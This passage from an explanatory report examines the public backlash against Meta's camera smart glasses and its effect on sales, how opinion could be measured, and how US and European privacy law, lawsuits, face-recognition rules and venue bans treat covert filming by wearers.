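- **Meta's own brand.** Meta Glasses had been on sale only since late June. If EssilorLuxottica earns less from one of those than from a Ray-Ban, its revenue could slow while the total number of pairs kept rising.

Results by region partly support the first explanation. According to ABC Bourse, wearables revenue in North America grew by a high single-digit percentage, so it must have grown by more than 20% elsewhere. Much of the public anger came from Britain and the rest of Europe, so a backlash strong enough to cause the slowdown should have hurt sales there most. It seems more likely that many of the keenest buyers in North America already have a pair. But the figure for other regions also includes Asia and Latin America, and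 fast growth there could hide a weak quarter in Europe.

Although growth slowed, EssilorLuxottica's wearables still brought in about €80 million more than in the same three months of 2025. The third-quarter results therefore rule out a collapse in demand like the one that ended Google Glass, but not a smaller effect. Growth might have been 30%, for example, if nobody had heard the nickname.

EssilorLuxottica's shares had nearly halved since the company reached a record value of €149 billion a year earlier. Analysts told Reuters that the slump began with concerns about governance and the smart glasses, particularly privacy and sales. The shares then rose more than 14% on the day after the results, because ordinary eyewear had sold well. These share movements show that investors take the backlash seriously, but investors have no special knowledge of whether customers do.

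Meta earns much more from advertisers than from people who buy its glasses. Robert Nagy of the agency Yango told AdNews in July that brands would move their budgets if women turned against Meta over the glasses. Maija Gwynn of Lexlab disagreed, noting that the Cambridge Analytica scandal had not changed what advertisers spent in the long run. So far she seems to be right. In the quarter that followed, Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each on average, according to 杨. A few brands may have left without visibly changing figures that size.

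### What people who don't own a pair think

The glasses can sell well despite strong objections, because most of the people who object were never going to buy them. Even if every pair sold in 2025 had gone to a different American, about 98% of Americans would not have bought one, and all of them could dislike the glasses without reducing Meta's sales.

Public opinion is much less well measured than sales. *Mind the Gap*, a study of 525 people in China, supports the idea that wearers and bystanders want different things, but it doesn't measure how many people in Europe or the United States object to the glasses.

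In *The connected gaze* (2026), Yann Bruna, a sociologist at the University of Paris-Nanterre, looked at the question through interviews. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, commissioned the report but does not necessarily share his views. He found that acceptance depended heavily on the setting, with workplaces and schools raising different problems from places where people more or less expect a camera.

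Bruna also reports that people see the glasses as a way to collect evidence in everyday disputes, and that some non-users begin to imagine what they could do "if I had those". A bystander who resents being filmed by a neighbor may therefore want a pair for protection. If that reaction is common, distrust of the glasses could lead some people to buy them. Interviews can show that people reason this way but not how many do.

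### What would show that minds had changed

A campaign can raise sales without making anyone more comfortable near the glasses. Pollsters would need to ask comparable samples the same question over time, preferably starting before Jenner's launch, to find out whether Meta's campaign has changed public opinion.

YouGov's *Would you support or oppose a ban on smart glasses* (2026), one of the polling firm's daily questions, is a possible model. On 3 December YouGov asked people in Britain about a ban in public spaces on "glasses that have built in cameras and internet connectivity". The wording is clear and doesn't steer people towards an answer by mentioning harassment or the benefits for blind people. It also rightly excludes Meta's camera-free pair. But a ban is the most drastic remedy, so someone who hates sitting opposite a person wearing Ray-Ban Metas may still oppose one. "Public spaces"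 could also mean a street to one person and a swimming pool to another. A second question about how comfortable people feel near a wearer would detect changes that this one misses.

Even a clear change in opinion over time would not prove that the campaign caused it, because news stories about the glasses appear every week and could also change opinion. To isolate the campaign's effect, researchers could run an experiment in which one group sees the LISA advertisement, another sees Meta's explanation of its safeguards and a third sees an advertisement for ordinary sunglasses. They would then ask everyone whether they would buy the glasses and whether they would mind a stranger wearing them nearby. With about 1,600 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. A second interview a month later would show whether the effect lasted. The advertisement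 could make people keener to buy the glasses without easing their objection to sitting beside someone who wears them.

Measuring the effect of the backlash on demand would take sales data that only Meta, EssilorLuxottica and their retailers have. A well-publicized case of covert filming usually gets the most attention near where it happened, so researchers could compare weekly sales in that city with sales in similar cities, before and after the story appeared. It would also help to include returns, since a buyer who feels like a creep in the first week may take the glasses back.

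Meta could also look at how many owners use their glasses. Key features require its app, so the company should be able to tell roughly how many pairs connect each day. If that number fell in July while sales did not, the backlash would have led existing owners to leave their glasses at home.

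## How laws, courts and venues treat smart glasses

Many people who object to camera glasses want legal limits on them. Few laws mention smart glasses, so courts mostly have to apply older rules on eavesdropping, voyeurism and personal data. These rules often treat sound and pictures differently.

### Filming a stranger in a café

Suppose a man wearing Ray-Ban Metas starts talking to a woman in a café, films her without telling her and posts the video publicly on Instagram.

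In the United States, a man who films people in a café with smart glasses and posts the video would probably face little legal trouble. People can generally film what they see in a place open to the public, and the First Amendment protects much of what they publish. State voyeurism laws mostly cover filming people who are undressed or in a private place, and harassment laws usually require repeated conduct. The café's owner can make him leave, but that doesn't remove a video he has already posted.

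Recording the sound is legally riskier for him. Federal law and most states let anyone who takes part in a conversation record it, but around a dozen states require everyone's consent. California's rule covers only confidential conversations, and a court might decide that a conversation in a busy café isn't confidential because people there expect others to overhear them. Massachusetts bans secret recording of speech much more broadly, so the same video could be a crime in Boston. The man could argue that the recording wasn't secret because his capture LED was blinking, but that defense is weak if she didn't know what the light meant.

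*Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Louisiana passed a law this year requiring wearers of smart glasses to notify people in direct conversations when they record or transcribe, with some exceptions.

French law gives the woman more legal options. The country's data protection regulator, CNIL, explains in *Smart glasses: the CNIL calls for vigilance* (2026) that Article 9 of the Civil Code protects privacy in public as well as private places, so she could sue over the video. Article 226-1 of the Penal Code punishes recording someone's image in a private place without consent with a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. A café probably doesn't count as private, but the same article also covers words spoken privately or in confidence, wherever the speaker is. It presumes consent when someone records openly and the other person could have objected but didn't.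 That presumption would help a man holding up a phone much more than one recording with smart glasses.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies when the man posts the video. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), the law exempts purely personal or household activity, such as sharing a video only with a friend or relative. By posting the video for anyone to see, the man loses the exemption and becomes a "controller", the person legally responsible for the data. He needs a lawful reason to use the woman's image and has to tell her about it, and she can ask him to erase it.

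These rights help only if she finds the video and can work out who posted it.

### What Meta owes the people in view

The household exemption may cover a wearer who posts nothing and only asks the assistant what a woman nearby is reading, but it does not cover Meta. Meta analyzes a picture of her to answer the question, and the EDPB says the provider may then be a controller. A provider in that position should not rely on its users to tell bystanders what is happening.

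This is awkward for Meta because the capture LED doesn't have to blink when the assistant takes a picture, so bystanders may get no notice from Meta even when the wearer does nothing wrong. The statement isn't binding, but national regulators enforce the GDPR and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue.

Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, wants recording signals that are "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date". She suggests bright lights, sounds, phone notifications or distinctive designs. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a study by HateAid, a German group that campaigns against online abuse, in which 61% of adults did not correctly recognize the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal. HateAid is also seeking a sales ban, so an independent repeat of the study would be useful.

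Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses* reports that Meta has answered European critics by pointing to its existing safeguards. However, those safeguards mainly cover ordinary photos and videos.

The EU may soon loosen its rules on AI training. In October, EU governments agreed on changes to the GDPR that would explicitly accept a company's "legitimate interest" as a basis for training AI on personal data. The European Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, but the governments removed it. Soares says companies could sometimes continue using a person's data despite an objection. The changes are not yet law. For bystanders the difference may be smaller than it sounds, since they can't object to the use of a picture they don't know exists.

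### Investigations and new bills

Paris prosecutors confirmed in mid-September that they had opened at least one criminal investigation into sexual harassment with smart glasses (Colliander, *Åklagare utreder AI-glasögon*, 2026). By 22 September they had opened several, after women complained that men had filmed them in the street. The prosecutors did not name the brand of glasses (B.T., *Frankrig undersøger brug af intelligente briller til at filme kvinder*, 2026), so these are not investigations of Meta.

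The table shows the main official steps in 2026. *La CNIL alerte sur les lunettes connectées* (Cadot, 2026) gives the date of the French warning, and Soares and Sataua describe most of the other steps.

| Date | Body | Action | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | CNIL, France | Warned the public and began a plan of action | EDPB statement in October |
| 2 September | Hamburg's parliament | Called for a ban on public transport and in swimming pools | A request, not yet a ban |
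| September | Paris prosecutors | Opened several investigations | No findings announced |
| September | Governor of California | Vetoed a bill on recording signals | Existing law still applies |
| 2026 | Louisiana | Required wearers to give notice in direct conversations | Enacted |
| 13 October | EDPB | Set out the duties of makers and wearers | Not binding |
| October | Pennsylvania House committee | Advanced a bill on recording signals and biometric data | Not yet law |
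| 19 November | Dutch Data Protection Authority | Advised against buying camera glasses for general use | Advice "for now" |
| By 2 December | Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain | Asked for a common EU position | No new EU law |

The Dutch regulator gave the most direct advice, after examining six models. It also urged venue owners to ban the glasses in their house rules. The optician chain Hans Anders had already stopped selling Ray-Ban Metas in its Dutch and Belgian shops in October.

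California's bill, SB 1130, would have had the widest effect on manufacturers. From 2028, wearable devices sold in the state would have needed a light, sound or other signal strong enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. If HateAid's figure is right, Meta's current light might have failed that test. A person could have faced up to a year in jail and a $1,500 fine for disabling the signal, or for recording people without explicit consent in a business where they reasonably expected privacy. A company that knowingly sold devices without the signal would have faced civil penalties of up to $2,500.

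Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that invasive uses of the technology "demand a legislative response", but objected that the bill could cover smartwatches and other everyday devices and that it duplicated existing law. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, had also opposed the bill as duplicative.

Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603 would require a recording light and includes fines for retailers, according to *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light* (Littlechild, June 2026). The fines could help enforce the rule against a small foreign brand that has no office in the state, but not against someone who orders a pair from abroad.

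### Lawsuits against Meta

Everything in the "claim" column below is an allegation.

| Who acted, and where | Against whom | Claim or demand | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 70 owners and bystanders; federal court, California | Meta | It exposed private footage to contractors and used it to train AI | Amended on 31 August; bystander class still only proposed in October |
| One owner; federal court, California | Meta | His glasses recorded conversations without the trigger words | Filed as a proposed class action in October |
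| Consumentenbond, Offlimits and The Firewall; Amsterdam | Meta | Stop sales, change existing glasses and stop training AI on people in the Netherlands | Heard on 26 November; ruling due by 24 December |
| Federation of German Consumer Organizations | Ray-Ban, with separate proceedings against Meta | Buyers were not told that using the glasses in public can break privacy law; misleading advertising | Begun on 24 November |
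| HateAid; Germany | Managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers | Criminal complaint seeking a sales ban on one Ray-Ban Meta model | Filed in August; a complaint is not a charge |

The first American case began with owners who said Meta had not told them that contractors would review their videos. The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026) reports that the amended version added people who never owned the glasses. This change is significant because Meta can point out that owners accepted its terms, which mention human review, but it cannot say the same of bystanders.

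Bystanders have a different problem, because they have to show that Meta received footage of them. The activist Theresia Crone told Soares that it is "really difficult to prove that your data was used for AI training". A court can order Meta to hand over records, but someone still has to match an unnamed face in a video to a person with a claim. The judge would also have to decide whether bystanders' situations are similar enough for one case, since a woman filmed in her bedroom and a man filmed walking past a tourist have little in common legally.

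Some plaintiffs are also testing claims that don't depend on data protection law, which is weaker in the United States. *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a 230-page class action that combines wiretapping claims with claims that the glasses are a defective product. Wiretapping claims can be expensive for a defendant because the laws often set a sum for each violation. In California the sum is $5,000, so 100,000 successful claims would cost $500 million even if nobody could prove a financial loss. A product claim could force a design change, which matters more than damages to people who encounter the glasses in future.

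Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* describes the central allegation in the October case. The allegation is fairly believable, since Meta acknowledges in its privacy notice that accidental recordings can happen. But federal wiretapping law punishes intentional interception, so the owner has to show more than a recording triggered by misheard speech.

The Dutch case could have the quickest effect. Offlimits and The Firewall argue that the glasses break criminal laws against filming people without their consent, according to Darroch (2026) in *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses*. Before going to court, they demanded that Meta withdraw the glasses. Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, argued the case alongside them at the hearing, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret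 filming*.

The groups' case is difficult because the wearer does the filming. Phone makers don't break the law when a customer films someone secretly, and Meta can make the same argument about its glasses. The groups need to persuade the court that the design makes covert filming too easy. A sales ban would leave existing owners with their cameras, so changing glasses already in use, as the groups demand, could protect more people in the short run.

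Germany bans devices that look like everyday objects and are meant to film or listen to people without their noticing. Regulators used an earlier version of the law in 2017 against My Friend Cayla, a doll with a hidden microphone. Ray-Ban Metas look like an everyday object, but Meta can argue that glasses with a recording light are not meant for secret filming.

### Face recognition

Illinois has one of the strictest American laws on face recognition. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies and individuals to get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation or $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under this law over software that suggested names for faces in photos.

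If Meta's reported "Name Tag" feature scanned the faces of 500 strangers a wearer passed in Chicago in one day, the claims could reach $500,000 at the lower rate. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method, but scans of new strangers would still add to the total.

Meta may have a defense if the face data never leaves the wearer's phone. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court ruled for Apple in a case about face data stored on users' own devices, because Apple did not control the data. The app that Buchodi examined also stored and compared faces on the phone. But Apple's customers, unlike a stranger on the sidewalk, had chosen to use its features. If Meta won on this point, the wearer might count as the one who collected the scan, which few buyers would expect.

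In the EU, a company usually needs a person's explicit consent to use face data for identification. Friends could give that consent by signing up for Name Tag, but the glasses would also have to scan strangers to check whether they were friends. The G7 privacy authorities' compendium on smart glasses (2026) notes that it can be practically impossible to get consent from people in the background. A version that identified anyone with a public Instagram account would be even harder to defend, because making a profile public doesn't mean agreeing to a face scan.

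The GDPR is a bigger obstacle to Name Tag in the EU than the AI Act, whose ban on identifying faces live in public places applies to police, not to consumers. The AI Act also forbids building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. That rule affects face search engines, such as the one the Harvard students connected to their Ray-Bans, more than it affects a list of the wearer's friends.

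Pennsylvania's bill is simpler than either approach. It would ban devices from using biometric data to identify anyone other than the user. That would block almost all uses of Name Tag, including telling blind people which friend has just walked in, unless legislators made an exception for people who agree to be identified.

### Places that ban the glasses

Courts have the strongest reasons to ban smart glasses and the best means of enforcing a ban. Visitors to courts in England and Wales must hand in Meta's smart glasses at the entrance and can collect them when they leave, according to Eunews. The authorities feared that people would record testimony or photograph witnesses. Philadelphia's courts ban all smart glasses, and violators can be arrested. The G7 compendium also mentions exam rooms, where the glasses' camera and assistant would help people cheat.

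Other bans depend more on cooperation. According to Hutchinson, British pubs, restaurants, theaters and cinema chains have banned the glasses, as has the hacker conference DEF CON. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement told its staff not to wear Ray-Ban Metas, saying they count as personal body-worn cameras and aren't allowed in federal workplaces. In France, companies have been asking CNIL whether they may ban the glasses at work.

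A pub has no security desk, so its staff have to spot the glasses themselves. HateAid found that 65% of people could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. A determined wearer will often get in, especially if the room is dark. Staff will also sometimes stop the wrong person, such as someone wearing the camera-free Burbank.

House rules are still useful because they let staff ask a wearer to take the glasses off without proving that he filmed anyone. Under such a rule, the woman in the café could complain about the glasses themselves. Considerate wearers would also know what to do before anyone confronted them.

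People who need their glasses to see can't leave them at the door. A theater could keep stickers to cover the camera lens, but the microphones would still work, and blind visitors may need the camera. California's bill exempted some assistive uses. Venues could also allow the glasses for people who explain that they need them, although disabled people would then have to discuss their needs and ask permission, which other visitors never have to do.

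Bans on specific brands will also become outdated quickly. A rule that names only Meta would ban the Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which can't film, but allow another company's camera glasses. A better rule would cover any face-worn device with a camera and deal separately with microphones where sound recording is a concern.

### A new law or the old ones?

Existing law works reasonably well for the most serious crimes. Massachusetts prosecutors did not need a law on smart glasses to bring 69 charges against a man accused of photographing children at a Boston spray pool, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026). Witnesses said he used both a phone and camera glasses. He has pleaded not guilty. A law that covers secret filming with any device will also still apply when the camera is in a brooch instead of glasses.

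Officials have often preferred to rely on existing law. In 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no urgent need for a law specific to smart glasses. Meta had not yet sold any camera glasses, so that view is weak evidence about whether such a law is needed now. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, recently said the glasses need safeguards but expressed confidence in the EU's existing rules.

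The case for a law specific to smart glasses is stronger for ordinary encounters. Prosecutors usually act after the filming, against one wearer at a time, and only if the victim finds out. A law on the design would apply to every pair before anyone buys it. Meta includes a recording light partly by choice and decides when it comes on. In most American states, the company could dim the light in next year's model without breaking any law written for glasses. A legal minimum standard for the light would also apply to cheaper rivals that care less about their reputation.

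Louisiana's law is weaker than one requiring manufacturers to warn people, because it relies on the wearer to speak up. It gives the woman in the café a clearer complaint, but a man who wants to film her secretly will ignore it. Newsom objected that a law on manufacturers would also affect smartwatches, but a bill could avoid this by covering only cameras worn on the face. His objection that it would duplicate existing laws is less convincing, since the laws he cited punish people who record and don't require manufacturers to warn anyone.

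Even if the law requires a signal, people still have to understand it. Legislators could require the signal to pass a test rather than specify its brightness. For example, nine out of ten people who have never used the glasses might have to notice the signal during an ordinary conversation and know what it means. Manufacturers could then choose between a light, a sound and a more obvious frame. If none of these passed, legislators would have a much stronger reason to consider a ban.
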